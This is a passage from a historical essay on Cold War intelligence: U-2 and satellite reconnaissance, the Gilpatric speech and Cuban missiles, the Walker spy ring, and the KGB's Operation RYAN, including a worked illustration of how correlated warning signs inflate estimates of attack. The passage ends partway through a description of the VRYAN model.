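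The number of warheads soon grew faster than the number of launchers. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the American ICBM force carried about 2,200 warheads by the mid-1970s, on the same 1,054 launchers it had in 1968. The Soviets deployed their first missile with separately aimed warheads in 1974 and were soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. Some American intelligence projections were for as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s.

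## How the watched side reacted

In 1955 Soviet leaders turned down an American offer to let each side photograph the other from the air. Over the following years they protested against American balloons and aircraft, and built missiles that could shoot the aircraft down. American officials announced some of what they had learned from spying, and Soviet planners had to assume that the Americans could attack any base they had photographed. In 1972 Soviet leaders agreed not to hide their missile launchers from American satellites.

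### The Gilpatric speech

On 21 October 1961, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric told business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States was far ahead. The agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25 a month earlier. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts from the speech. Gilpatric said the country had 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union by refuelling in flight, and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles of all ranges. He claimed that the American weapons that survived a Soviet surprise attack would be at least as destructive as everything the Soviets could launch in that attack. He added that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to take Soviet boasts at face value.

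He did not say how the government knew. But the president had campaigned on a missile gap a year earlier, so Soviet officers could guess that his administration would not say this unless it had seen the bases.

The speech was a deliberate use of intelligence. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), Gilpatric recalled that the White House and the Pentagon both drafted parts of it, President Kennedy read it in advance, and the Secretary of State made changes. The administration wanted to warn Moscow over Berlin, where the two sides were arguing about Western access, and to get the NATO allies to strengthen their conventional forces. Gilpatric went straight on to see the British, Italian and West German defence ministers, and found that the published figures made his negotiations easier. He said the administration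 also wanted to show Khrushchev that it did not feel weak after the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by CIA-backed exiles in April 1961.

Gilpatric also described the expansion of the Polaris and Minuteman programmes that Kennedy had ordered in March, and a new missile for American bombers. Khrushchev learned from the same speech that his bluff had failed and that the American lead would grow, so it is hard to say which he reacted to.

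The Soviet defence minister, Marshal Malinovsky, answered Gilpatric within days at a party congress in Moscow. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke, so the decision to test was not a reply to him.

### Missiles for Cuba

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began to install nuclear missiles in Cuba. One explanation is that Khrushchev had used boasts to make up for a shortage of ICBMs and needed a quick substitute once the Americans had exposed him. He had hundreds of medium-range missiles that could hit Europe but not the United States. From Cuba they could hit much of the country. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers at home, and the 40 launchers planned for Cuba would have roughly doubled the number of its land-based launchers within range of American cities, at far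 less cost than building the same number of ICBM sites.

The choice of weapons supports this explanation. Khrushchev could have tried to stop an invasion of Cuba with troops and short-range weapons, which he also sent. The R-12 and longer-range R-14 missiles could reach Washington, so they were useful for much more than defending the island. But threatening American cities might also have been the surest way to prevent an invasion, so the choice does not settle the question.

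Khrushchev said that he put missiles in Cuba to protect the island. Garthoff, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, notes that Khrushchev's memoir was for a long time almost the only source on the decision. He prepared it from memory, without official records, and it tells the story as he wanted people to remember it. He wrote that the idea came to him while he was visiting Bulgaria in May 1962. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Cuban missile crisis*, he presented it to the Presidium, the party's ruling committee, as a way to defend Cuba. Only Anastas Mikoyan dared to call it dangerous. An enlarged meeting of the Presidium approved the plan unanimously on 24 May.

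The American threat to Cuba was real, and Khrushchev's government was receiving fragmentary reports of Operation Mongoose, a secret American programme to destabilise the Cuban government. Colhoun's *The Untold Origins of the Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, also learned of large American exercises rehearsing an invasion. Colhoun concludes that these moves weighed heavily in Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba. If he is right, Soviet spying on the United States did more to bring about the crisis than American spying on the Soviet Union.

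Historians who have worked with Soviet records disagree about how to weigh Khrushchev's motives for sending missiles to Cuba. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali think he wanted both to protect Cuba and to improve his position in the nuclear balance. Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov put the defence of the Cuban revolution first. Vladimir Malin, a party official, took notes at a Presidium meeting on 21 May 1962 that could support either view. They record Khrushchev asking how to help Cuba hold out, and also calling the deployment an offensive policy. The Cold War International History Project (2024), which publishes documents from communist archives, has printed a conversation from 30 October 1962 in which Khrushchev explained his motives to the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný. Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles two days earlier, so he had every reason to present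 the affair as a success.

The Gilpatric speech came seven months before the Presidium vote, so it could have influenced the decision, but the dates don't show that it did. In those months the KGB also reported on American plans for Cuba, and American missiles in Turkey, across the Black Sea from Bulgaria, became ready to fire. Khrushchev already knew how few ICBMs he had. He learned from the speech that the Americans knew too and were willing to say so in public, though he had probably suspected this from McNamara's remark to reporters in February 1961 and Alsop's column in September.

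It is reasonable to think that Soviet inferiority helped lead Khrushchev to place missiles in Cuba, and that Gilpatric's speech made the problem more urgent, but the speech's own effect is unproven. The American lead would have worried Khrushchev even if Gilpatric had stayed silent. To show that the exposure mattered, a historian would need evidence that Khrushchev treated the loss of his bluff as a problem separate from the lead.

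Soviet resentment also came partly from a lack of American intelligence. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* argues that belief in the missile gap increased tension and contributed to the deployment of American missiles in Europe. These included the missiles in Turkey, which Khrushchev resented. If the United States had known in 1957 how few ICBMs the Soviet Union would have in 1961, it would have had less reason to send the missiles.

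A U-2 also exposed the Soviet plan when it photographed the missile sites on 14 October 1962, and Kennedy confronted Khrushchev before the Soviets had finished work on all of them. Khrushchev then promised to remove the missiles, and U-2s checked that he did. Kennedy could accept the promise partly because the flights let him verify it. *The U-2, OXCART, and the SR-71* (Richelson 2002), a collection of declassified documents, reproduces a report on an April 1963 flight in which interpreters describe one site as apparently abandoned.

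The exposure may also have sped up the Soviet build-up at home. Soviet ICBM launchers rose from 91 in mid-1963 to 720 by October 1967, and many writers attribute this to the humiliation over Cuba. But Soviet leaders approved the development of the SS-9 in April 1962, six months after the Gilpatric speech and before they decided to send missiles to Cuba. They approved the SS-11, which became the most numerous Soviet ICBM, in 1963, about five months after the crisis. Both dates are also consistent with the simpler explanation that the Soviet Union had always intended to build a large force once it had a good missile.

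### Open Skies

President Eisenhower tried to get Soviet consent before he sent aircraft over the Soviet Union. At the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, he proposed what became known as Open Skies. Each country would let the other use airfields and other facilities and photograph all of its military installations. Khrushchev rejected the offer almost at once as a plan for espionage.

He had a point, since a closed country had far more to lose from an equal exchange of aerial photographs than an open one. The flights would have shown that the Soviet bomber force was small, and where to find it.

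Before the Soviets rejected Open Skies, Eisenhower said that he would give the proposal one shot, and that if they refused, "we'll fly the U-2". Lockheed delivered the first U-2 to the Nevada test site on 25 July, four days after his speech in Geneva. Pedlow and Welzenbach (1992), in *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*, the fuller version of their history of the U-2, present Open Skies as a sincere attempt to avoid secret flights and their risks. Eisenhower could want an agreement and still prepare to do without one, but to Moscow he would have seemed to be asking permission for flights he intended to make anyway.

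### Balloons and the first protests

The first large programme after Geneva used balloons. Eisenhower approved it in December 1955, and by the end of February 1956 the Air Force had released 516 camera balloons from western Europe to drift across the Soviet Union and China. It recovered 46 cameras, 34 of which had taken useful photographs.

The Soviet government sent strongly worded notes to the United States and to the countries that had allowed the launches. It also showed fallen balloons, cameras and transmitters to the world's press in Moscow. The Air Force had said the balloons were for weather research. Eisenhower stopped the launches because he thought the photographs were not worth the legitimate irritation the balloons caused. When the Air Force proposed a higher-flying version five weeks later, he said he was "not interested in any more balloons".

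The U-2 flights of July 1956 caused less of a public row. The Polish and Czechoslovak governments followed the Soviet note of 10 July with protests of their own. Washington replied to Moscow that no American "military planes" had flown over the Soviet Union on the days in question, which was literally true because the CIA's U-2s were civilian aircraft. The State Department printed the Soviet note and the American reply that month, but neither government told the public what the aircraft was, and Moscow had no wreckage to display.

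Eisenhower understood how the flights looked to the Soviets. He told Allen Dulles on 19 July that if the Soviets flew over the United States, "the reaction would be drastic". In October he said that world opinion would see the flights as "provocative and unjustified". He knew that American aircraft over Soviet cities were harder to explain than aircraft at home, whatever his intentions. Soviet radar operators had mistaken the U-2 for a bomber, which at that height could have carried a nuclear weapon.

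### The silence before May 1960

U-2 flights became rarer after 1956, apart from seven over the Soviet Union in 23 days of August 1957. When they resumed over Soviet missile areas in the winter of 1959–60, Moscow stopped protesting. British pilots flew two of the missions, in December 1959 and February 1960. According to Richelson's *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51* (2013), Eisenhower saw British participation as a way to confuse the Soviets about who was responsible and to share the risk. The lack of protest encouraged him to approve more flights.

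An American pilot flew over the missile and nuclear test sites of Central Asia on 9 April 1960, and again the Soviet Union did not protest. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, later said this was "virtually inviting us to repeat the sortie".

The Soviets had stopped protesting the flights but had not accepted them. Khrushchev probably kept quiet because a protest would only have publicized that he could not stop them. Equipment aboard the April aircraft showed that Soviet radar had picked it up early, and Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that his anti-aircraft crews should have shot it down but were "caught napping". His designers had built a missile that could reach the U-2, and the army had placed batteries near the sites that U-2s often photographed.

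In March, Air Force experts warned the CIA that the new missile had a high probability of hitting an aircraft at 70,000 feet if the missile crew had enough warning. Pedlow and Welzenbach think that years of success had made the CIA's managers overconfident. The agencies also badly wanted photographs of suspected missile bases to settle the argument over the missile gap. Uncertainty about Soviet missiles therefore led the Americans to take a larger risk of provoking the Soviets.

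### The shootdown and the Paris summit

The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France planned to meet in Paris on 16 May 1960. Eisenhower had remarked in February that the Soviets could display a lost aircraft in Moscow and ruin his effectiveness at such a meeting. He still approved one more flight, provided it took place by 1 May.

Francis Gary Powers took off from Pakistan on 1 May, the last permitted day, to fly across the Soviet Union to Norway. Every earlier flight had gone in partway and come out on roughly the same side. May Day was a public holiday with few other aircraft in the air, and Soviet radar found him before he reached the border. The authorities cleared civilian aircraft from a large part of the country, and as many as 13 fighters tried and failed to reach him. About four and a half hours into the flight, a missile exploded just behind the U-2 at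 70,500 feet, near the city of Sverdlovsk. Another missile from the same salvo hit one of the Soviet fighters. Powers parachuted out and the Soviets captured him.

The American government believed that no pilot could survive such a crash, and said a weather aircraft had strayed from Turkey. Khrushchev announced on 5 May that his forces had shot down a spy plane, but did not mention the pilot. He waited for the Americans to repeat their story, then revealed on 7 May that Powers was alive and had confessed. Four days later Eisenhower publicly took responsibility. In 1956 two of his scientific advisers, Killian and Edwin Land, had suggested that if a U-2 came down the government should say it flew "to guard against surprise attack", but nobody pursued the idea. A frank statement would still have angered Moscow, but Khrushchev could not have caught the president in a lie.

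At Paris, Khrushchev demanded an apology for the U-2 flights. Eisenhower said he had suspended them and would not resume them, but he refused to apologise. The summit ended, and so did Eisenhower's plans to visit the Soviet Union. The meeting might have failed anyway, because the two sides were far apart on Berlin, but the U-2 flights gave Khrushchev a reason to leave before anyone found out whether they could agree.

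The talks on banning nuclear tests suffered too. American, British and Soviet negotiators had been meeting in Geneva since 1958, and the leaders had hoped to make progress in Paris on the remaining disputes, including how many inspections each country would allow on its territory. Soviet officials had long suspected that foreign inspectors would be spies, and they could now point to Powers. The negotiators kept meeting but reached no agreement while Eisenhower was in office. In 1963 the three governments agreed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect without sending inspectors into each other's countries. The treaty did not cover underground tests. It is unclear whether a successful summit would have produced a wider ban, but espionage had clearly damaged the prospects for agreed inspection.

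The effects spread to American allies. In July, Japan asked the United States to remove its U-2s after press complaints about spy planes on Japanese soil. On 1 July, a Soviet fighter shot down an American Air Force reconnaissance plane off the Kola Peninsula. The United States said the plane had been over international waters, and the Soviet Union said it had entered Soviet airspace.

### Why satellites caused less alarm

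The first Corona film came back within four months of the shootdown, and no crisis followed. Moscow objected, and in June 1962 it proposed at the United Nations that states should not use satellites to gather intelligence over foreign countries. It dropped the demand the following year.

Part of the explanation is the physical difference between aircraft and satellites. An aircraft over Sverdlovsk could turn towards Moscow, and nobody on the ground could be sure what it was carrying. Satellites followed orbits that Soviet radar operators could track and predict. They carried no pilot to put on trial, and their film capsules came down near Hawaii, where the Soviets could not seize them.

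The law was also less clear for satellites than for aircraft. Every government accepted that a state controlled the air above its territory, but governments had not agreed how high that control went. The Soviet Union had flown Sputnik over the United States and many other countries in 1957 without asking permission, so its leaders could hardly complain about American satellites without drawing attention to their own. After 1962 they had another reason to keep quiet, because the Soviet Union had begun flying its own photographic satellites and would have lost them under a ban.

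Secrecy also helped. Both governments knew about the American photographic satellites, but the United States did not officially acknowledge them until 1978, so Soviet leaders did not have to respond publicly to each new flight to save face. Khrushchev had lost the option of staying quiet in May 1960, when he showed the world the wreckage of an American U-2 spy plane and its captured pilot.

The Americans could have gone back to aircraft. From 1958 the CIA developed Oxcart, a successor to the U-2 designed to fly at more than three times the speed of sound. According to Richelson's collection, it never flew over the Soviet Union, partly because the satellites worked and partly because American leaders would not take the risk. Satellites gave the Americans far more photographs than the U-2 had and caused far less trouble, so the choice of method mattered as much as the amount of intelligence.

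### Counting a base and aiming at it

A photograph detailed enough for analysts to count launchers also shows where they are. A Soviet general who learned that the Americans had found his base therefore could not tell whether they wanted to estimate the size of his force or destroy it.

The agencies that chose what U-2s should photograph wanted the film for both purposes. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that the CIA's members of the selection committee emphasised factories, power stations and nuclear plants, while the armed services cared more about the location and strength of enemy forces. The Air Force especially wanted to find airfields and radars, which its bombers would have to attack or avoid in a war.

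Even the balloons had helped with this. Each carried a steel bar 91 centimetres long, which by chance matched the wavelength of a common Soviet radar. When such a radar swept a balloon, the bar resonated, and American and NATO stations outside the Soviet border could locate the transmitter. Their operators found previously unknown radars and learned how high Soviet fighters could fly and how Soviet units passed targets to one another. The CIA used this information to plan U-2 routes, but it was equally valuable to bomber crews.

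Better coordinates also make a missile more dangerous, even if the missile itself stays the same. Suppose its warhead typically lands two miles from its aim point and the map is wrong by three miles. Together, the two errors put the warhead about 3.6 miles from the target (the square root of 4 plus 9). Correcting the map cuts the typical miss to two miles. Satellite photographs made such corrections possible across the Soviet Union, where Western maps of remote areas had been poor.

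The number of targets also mattered. The eight launchers at the Yur'ya ICBM base were in pairs, and one large warhead could destroy a pair, so four accurate hits would have eliminated them all. If the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 working launchers, an attacker who had found them all might hope to destroy them. He would have had no realistic hope of destroying the 140 to 200 launchers the agencies had projected in 1960, which nobody could locate.

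*New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001) reports that key White House officials and Kennedy himself briefly considered proposals for a limited nuclear first strike during the 1961 Berlin crisis, around the time that the agencies were reducing their estimate. The timing does not prove that satellite photographs inspired the proposals. The planners also had to consider Soviet bombers, medium-range missiles and submarines, and Kennedy did not adopt the idea. Still, the estimate that reassured Americans about a Soviet attack also made an American one easier to imagine. Soviet leaders could work this out without seeing the proposals, because Gilpatric had told them that the Americans knew their weakness.

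The Soviets reacted sensibly, by making their missiles harder to destroy. In the 1960s they moved them from open pads to underground silos, spaced far enough apart that one warhead could not destroy two. They later built missiles on trucks and trains. All this cost money that they could have spent on more missiles or on something other than weapons. It did not necessarily make the race more dangerous, because a government that expects its missiles to survive has less reason to launch them early. But it gave the Americans a reason to buy more accurate missiles and more warheads.

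### What the Walker ring told Moscow

Satellites could count submarines in the shipyard, but the submarines' exact position at sea was unknown. In principle, each side could therefore know the size of the other's force without being able to destroy it. But the United States spent heavily on finding and following Soviet submarines by the noise they made.

Moscow learned about this from its own spies. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold secret cipher material to the KGB from the late 1960s until the FBI arrested him in 1985. He recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman. Their material let the Soviets read messages that the Navy believed were secure.

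*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, says that the Soviets learned much from the ring about American successes in tracking their submarines. The board concluded that they "probably had grave concerns" about whether submarines on patrol would survive. It was inferring what Soviet commanders thought from what they could have read.

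The news was worse for the Soviets because they kept few of their missile submarines at sea. According to the board, only 15 to 18 per cent were normally on patrol or on their way there, and the rest would have needed several days to get ready. If the Soviets had the full 62 boats that SALT I allowed, 9 to 11 would have been at sea. If the Americans could follow even half of those, five or six would have been left untracked.

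| Soviet force around 1980 | How ready it was, according to the board |
|---|---|
| Silo-based ICBMs | About 95 per cent ready to launch within minutes |
| Missile submarines | 15–18 per cent on patrol or in transit, the rest in port |
| Long-range bombers | None on runway alert, many hours or days to prepare |

The Soviets depended on missiles in silos, whose locations the Americans knew exactly, and if attacked would have had to launch them within minutes to save them. The most dangerous consequence of good intelligence is that a government that thinks the enemy can find all its weapons may decide it has to fire on warning, before it can be sure the warning is right.

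Soviet collection had been calming in other ways. The board thought that until the later 1970s Soviet leaders may have felt that American openness and their own intelligence services made a complete surprise unlikely. The Walker material did not contradict this, since it concerned what would happen to Soviet submarines in a war, not whether the Americans were planning to start one. But Moscow learned from it that this supposedly safe force was more vulnerable than it had known, and could now try to fix the weakness. Soviet submarines became much quieter during the 1980s, and many American naval officers partly blamed Walker.

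The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green argue that the American success was general. They find that the United States developed considerable ability to track both submarines and mobile missiles, during and after the Cold War, and that these forces were more vulnerable than most analysts thought. Analysts have usually assumed that such forces are so hard to find that any major power can keep some safe from a first strike. On Long and Green's account, intelligence was a large part of what made American missiles threatening to the Soviet force, since even an accurate warhead is no use against a submarine whose position is unknown.

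If they are right, improving America's ability to find Soviet weapons harmed Soviet security in roughly the same way as building more warheads would have, so it is misleading to treat reconnaissance simply as a way to calm a race. Moscow could see the satellites and, thanks to Walker, knew about some of the submarine tracking, but it could not have verified an American promise to use the results only for counting.

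The counterargument is that the Americans would have feared a hidden Soviet force more than one they could see. During the missile gap, the Air Force's projections stayed high even though nobody could find the missiles. Without any photographs, American presidents might have been more willing to believe that a Soviet attack was coming and less able to refuse the generals' requests for more missiles.

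This reply is strong for the years around 1960, when the Americans were arguing over whether a large Soviet force existed, but much weaker for the late 1970s. By then the Americans could count Soviet submarines from photographs of the shipyards, so they did not need to track each one at sea to avoid exaggerating the fleet. Tracking mainly helped them prepare to destroy the submarines in a war. On land, counting weapons is harder to separate from locating them, because anyone who has counted a silo knows where it is. The Soviet Union could protect its land-based missiles only by strengthening the silos, moving the missiles, or being ready to launch them quickly.

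## How Operation RYAN searched for signs of an attack

Operation RYAN, whose name abbreviates the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", was a Soviet attempt to gain days of warning by spotting the preparations that an American government would have to make before it attacked. Soviet leaders wanted this warning because they might have to launch their silo missiles within minutes. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, Soviet radars before the early 1980s probably gave about 13 minutes' warning of American ICBMs and 5 to 15 minutes' warning of submarine missiles. New radars and satellites had more than doubled the warning of ICBMs by 1983, but probably no more than three men could authorise a nuclear reply, and they might have had only ten minutes to confer and decide.

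### Andropov's premise

Yuri Andropov, the KGB chief who became Soviet leader in 1982, set the task in two secret speeches to KGB officers in March and May 1981. The National Security Archive (2018) published extracts from Ukrainian files. Andropov said that the West was speeding up its preparations for war, and that the main objective of Soviet intelligence was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. Brezhnev, then the Soviet leader, attended the second speech.

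Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, later gave a blunter account, which the CIA study *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) follows. In this version, Andropov told the May meeting that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack and that the KGB and the GRU would work together to detect it. The text of the speech confirms the order to watch for a strike, but it does not mention the name RYAN or the GRU's part.

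In private Andropov was less certain. In 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the East German Minister of State Security, that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to "checkmate" the Soviet Union without fighting, and added that he might be wrong. But Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that Andropov was probably the only Soviet leader he had served who believed an attack could come at any moment.

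The suspicion predated Ronald Reagan's presidency, which began in January 1981. The board cites a GRU paper of October 1980 that treated a directive by President Carter as preparation for a sudden first strike. Late that year Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told his officers that the party had warned them not to overlook a possible American missile attack. Fischer found no clear explanation of why the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, ordered a full alert when it did. He thinks memories of the German invasion of 1941 influenced the decision.

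### Orders and reports

KGB stations in the United States, western Europe, Japan and some Third World countries received their first RYAN instructions in November 1981. In January 1982 KGB headquarters told them to make the work a high priority that year. In March it sent the officer who coordinated the requirements to oversee the search in Washington. The station there formed a large unit for the work. According to the board, the FBI noticed that Soviet officers were trying harder to obtain American military plans, but did not detect the unit.

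In February 1983 the Centre sent each station chief a personal copy of a directive with seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to find out where government leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held, and what church leaders and bankers were doing. They also had to continuously watch the government and counter-intelligence bodies that would take part in a nuclear war, and report on them at least every two weeks. The Centre explained that a Western government that had decided to attack would need substantial time to prepare, and might disguise the preparations as an exercise.

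Gordievsky and the historian Christopher Andrew published the directive in 1991 but reproduced only the first page of the Russian original, and no one has published the rest. Later finds in other archives support Gordievsky's account of the programme.

The KGB did not set up a proper office to judge the answers until July 1984. Markus Wolf, who ran foreign intelligence for the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, described it in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984) after talks with General Lev Shapkin, a deputy of Kryuchkov's. He recorded that the KGB had set aside 300 posts for RYAN, 50 of them for a new division at headquarters. Two officers would be on duty around the clock. Other sections would keep the list of signs up to date, judge whether events amounted to a crisis, and coordinate the work.

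By then station chiefs reported monthly, and immediately if something urgent happened. The reports went straight to the head of KGB foreign intelligence, with a copy to the department that ran the station. Other officers removed anything that could identify the source before the analysts received raw reports. Yuri Shvets, who served in the Washington station, later wrote that information from the programme went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. So for the programme's first three years, the KGB collected signs of war, and probably sent some of them to the leadership, without a dedicated staff to assess them.

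### A catalogue of signs

By October 1983 the KGB's researchers had filled seven binders with possible signs of an attack. They condensed these into *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which the Stasi translated. For each of five areas, it lists the main tasks, the measures an attacker would take, and the detailed signs that would reveal those measures. The right-hand column below adds ordinary events that could produce some of the same signs.

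| Area | Signs in the catalogue | Possible ordinary cause |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Many official cars at the White House; leaders returning early from holiday; former presidents arriving in Washington | A foreign crisis or a state funeral |
| Military | Bombers outside the alert force loading nuclear weapons; missile submarines leaving port in a hurry; bans on leave | An exercise |
| Intelligence services | Closer surveillance of Soviet citizens; expulsions of Soviet officials | A spy scandal |
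| Civil defence | A mass campaign for blood donors; the closure of the largest museums | A blood shortage or building repairs |
| Economic | Mass slaughter of livestock; banks moving funds to Switzerland | Costly animal feed or a weak dollar |

The KGB considered some innocent explanations, such as repairs at a museum or an exercise at a base, but listed them in the catalogue as pretexts an attacker might use.

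Some of the signs were well chosen. Any observer would have had reason to worry if a government loaded nuclear weapons on bombers that did not normally carry them, or if its commanders asked NATO for permission to use such weapons. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer disagree about the rest in *Forecasting Nuclear War*. Nate Jones, a researcher at the National Security Archive, finds the full catalogue more rational than the shorter list that Gordievsky published. He points out that the watchers had identified the two aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war. Benjamin Fischer, by then retired from the CIA, thinks the scheme suited an earlier age, when states needed weeks to mobilise. He suspects that its designers were copying lessons from 1941, and that some signs, such as the slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Warsaw Pact would itself prepare for war.

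Both judgements can be right, because the most telling signs were the hardest to observe. A KGB officer could drive past the Pentagon and count lit windows, but he would have needed an agent near the president to learn of an order to launch. Shapkin told the East Germans that the first aim was to obtain the enemy's documents on a decision to attack, and that the list was for cases where they could not. In 1986 the East Germans conceded that they could not yet get advance warning of such a decision.

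In the same year the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of 292 signs, or 77 per cent, though "to varying degree". That percentage counts every sign equally, so coverage was still poor if the 66 uncovered signs included the few that mattered most.

### The East German partners

The East Germans were probably the KGB's most useful partners in this search. Wolf's service had agents inside NATO headquarters and across West Germany, and another branch of the Stasi intercepted Western communications. In 1981 Andropov thanked Mielke for a NATO manual and asked for more information about the alliance's preparations for war. The KGB supplied encrypted communications equipment in 1984 so that selected agents could report on RYAN quickly.

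The East Germans were late to build their own warning system. In February 1985 Mielke made early detection of a nuclear attack his ministry's absolute priority, but the East Germans then took more than a year to organise a situation centre that could follow the signs day and night. By then the tension that had produced RYAN was easing.

Mielke kept urging the KGB to look for other ways a war might start, especially a crisis in central Europe that turned into fighting on German soil, but the Soviets continued to concentrate on a surprise missile attack on their own country. After the Cold War, Wolf described his service's part in the alert as a burden, and he and his officers apparently regarded the threat as non-existent. But his note of August 1984 records full agreement with the KGB's approach. If Wolf, a senior officer with good sources inside NATO, kept such doubts off the record, a junior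 officer in a foreign capital was unlikely to put them in a cable.

### Why the reports pointed one way

The instructions presupposed an attack. The Centre ordered its officers to "uncover" preparations and divided the catalogue into tasks for doing so, but did not ask them to weigh other explanations for what they saw. Every warning system needs something to look for, and American agencies kept lists of signs of a Soviet attack too. But an analyst also needs to know what the rival's capital would look like if its government were merely angry, rearming or holding an exercise.

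Almost any event could then serve as a sign. In a monthly report meant to expose preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, the KGB (1986) listed stricter policing in West Germany, France, Japan and other countries, which those governments had introduced against terrorism. Another such report included a new FBI database of fingerprints from people who worked with nuclear material. A government might take either measure before a war, but both had ordinary peacetime explanations.

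Officers also sent alarming reports that they did not believe. Gordievsky said the Centre required them to, then became alarmed by the reports and demanded more, which he called a vicious circle. The officers' incentives make his account plausible. An officer lost nothing by reporting that a ministry's staff were working late if no war came, but if he left it out and war did come, he would have missed the one thing Andropov had told him not to miss. Even if a station described its report as a list of observations, the Centre could read it as a warning from people on the spot.

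Shapkin's remarks to the East Germans show that the KGB saw part of the danger. He worried that a large number of enemy measures might deceive the analysts, and wanted the list to include only steps that an attacker could not avoid. The KGB also gave operational officers tasks derived from the list rather than the list itself, partly to keep standard phrases out of their reports. The officers could still tell what answer was expected.

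The design's weakest point was that it gave little weight to reassuring evidence. Warsaw Pact spies at NATO headquarters knew the alliance's alert procedures in detail and could see that they were meant to detect a Soviet attack in time to defend against it. According to Fischer's later essay, the KGB and the Stasi replied that the same procedures could support an attack. The absence of a warning sign also proved little. Shapkin pointed out that about a third of American nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so the Americans could attack without taking every step on the list.

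RYAN could produce reassuring reports in later years. In May 1988 the KGB reported that American and NATO activity was essentially ordinary. Two months later it wrote that the situation in the Persian Gulf had not worsened as feared, but that American naval reinforcements could still lead to conflict. Vadim Bakatin, the last KGB chairman, dismissed RYAN as "window dressing" that produced regular assurances that no country intended to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. These examples come from years of improving relations. The monthly reports that researchers have found begin in August 1986, so they do not show how often the stations sent reassuring reports in 1983, or how the Centre received them.

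### One car park, worked through

The catalogue includes unusually full car parks near government buildings, and staff working in the evenings and on Sundays. No source gives figures for how often these signs appeared in Washington, so the following numbers are invented to show the reasoning.

Suppose the chance that the United States is preparing an attack in any given week is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the car parks are full in 90 per cent of weeks when it is preparing an attack and in 20 per cent of ordinary weeks. They are sometimes full in ordinary weeks because officials also work late on budgets, foreign wars and summits. Over 10,000 weeks, there would be one week of attack preparations and about 2,000 ordinary weeks with full car parks. An officer who sees a full car park should therefore put the chance of attack preparations at about 1 in 2,200. That is about 4.5 times the original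 chance (90 divided by 20), but it is still very low.

If the Centre receives several signs of the same strength and treats each as separate evidence, each one multiplies its estimate of the odds of an attack by 4.5.

| Signs received | Chance of attack if the starting chance is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of attack if the starting chance is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.045% | 4% |
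| 3 | 0.9% | 48% |
| 5 | 16% | 95% |
| 7 | 79% | Over 99% |

The calculation is wrong if the signs share a cause. A war in the Middle East could fill the car parks, bring ministers back from holiday, cancel speeches, put more guards on embassies and increase the messages between NATO capitals. If one crisis produces all seven signs, together they are little more evidence of an attack than the first sign alone, and the chance of an attack stays near 1 in 2,200. Reports from seven capitals would look like independent confirmation even if they all described the effects of one event.

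The table also shows why Andropov's premise mattered. An analyst who starts from 1 in 10,000 still thinks war is unlikely after three signs, while one who starts from 1 in 100 thinks it is about as likely as not. Nothing in the files suggests that KGB officers multiplied odds in this way. Fischer found no ranking of the signs, no numerical weights and no number of signs that would have amounted to a warning. But people make the same mistake informally when they grow more worried with each report without asking whether the reports are connected.

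Leaving out the quiet weeks makes the error worse. In this example, the car parks are empty 10 per cent of the time when an attack is being prepared and 80 per cent of the time in an ordinary week, so an empty car park divides the odds of an attack by eight. Suppose a station watches five unconnected signs of this kind and sees one, the average for an ordinary week. Reporting all five results cuts the odds of an attack to about one nine-hundredth of their original level, while reporting only the sign it saw raises them to 4.5 times that level.

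Shapkin's point about forces that were always ready is a fair reason to discount full car parks as well as empty ones. If the Americans could attack without extra work at the ministries, car parks would be no fuller than usual before an attack, and counting cars would be useless. The KGB therefore could not consistently explain away empty car parks as a disguise while treating full ones as a warning.

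The length of the list made the problem worse. If each of the 226 signs the Stasi could cover appeared by chance in only one week out of 20, its officers would see about 11 of them in an average peacetime week.

### The VRYAN model

The KGB also used a computer model, VRYAN, to estimate whether the United States was becoming strong enough to be tempted to attack. (The V stands for the Russian word for "surprise".) The board's 1990 review contains the fullest public description. The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979, after telling the Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance between the two countries without one.

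The model combined 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data. The board did not know what the items were, but had heard that the KGB based them on the factors it considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, with help from economists and military experts. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The KGB reportedly sent the results to the Politburo every month.

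| Soviet power, with American power set at 100 | Meaning, according to the board's sources |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
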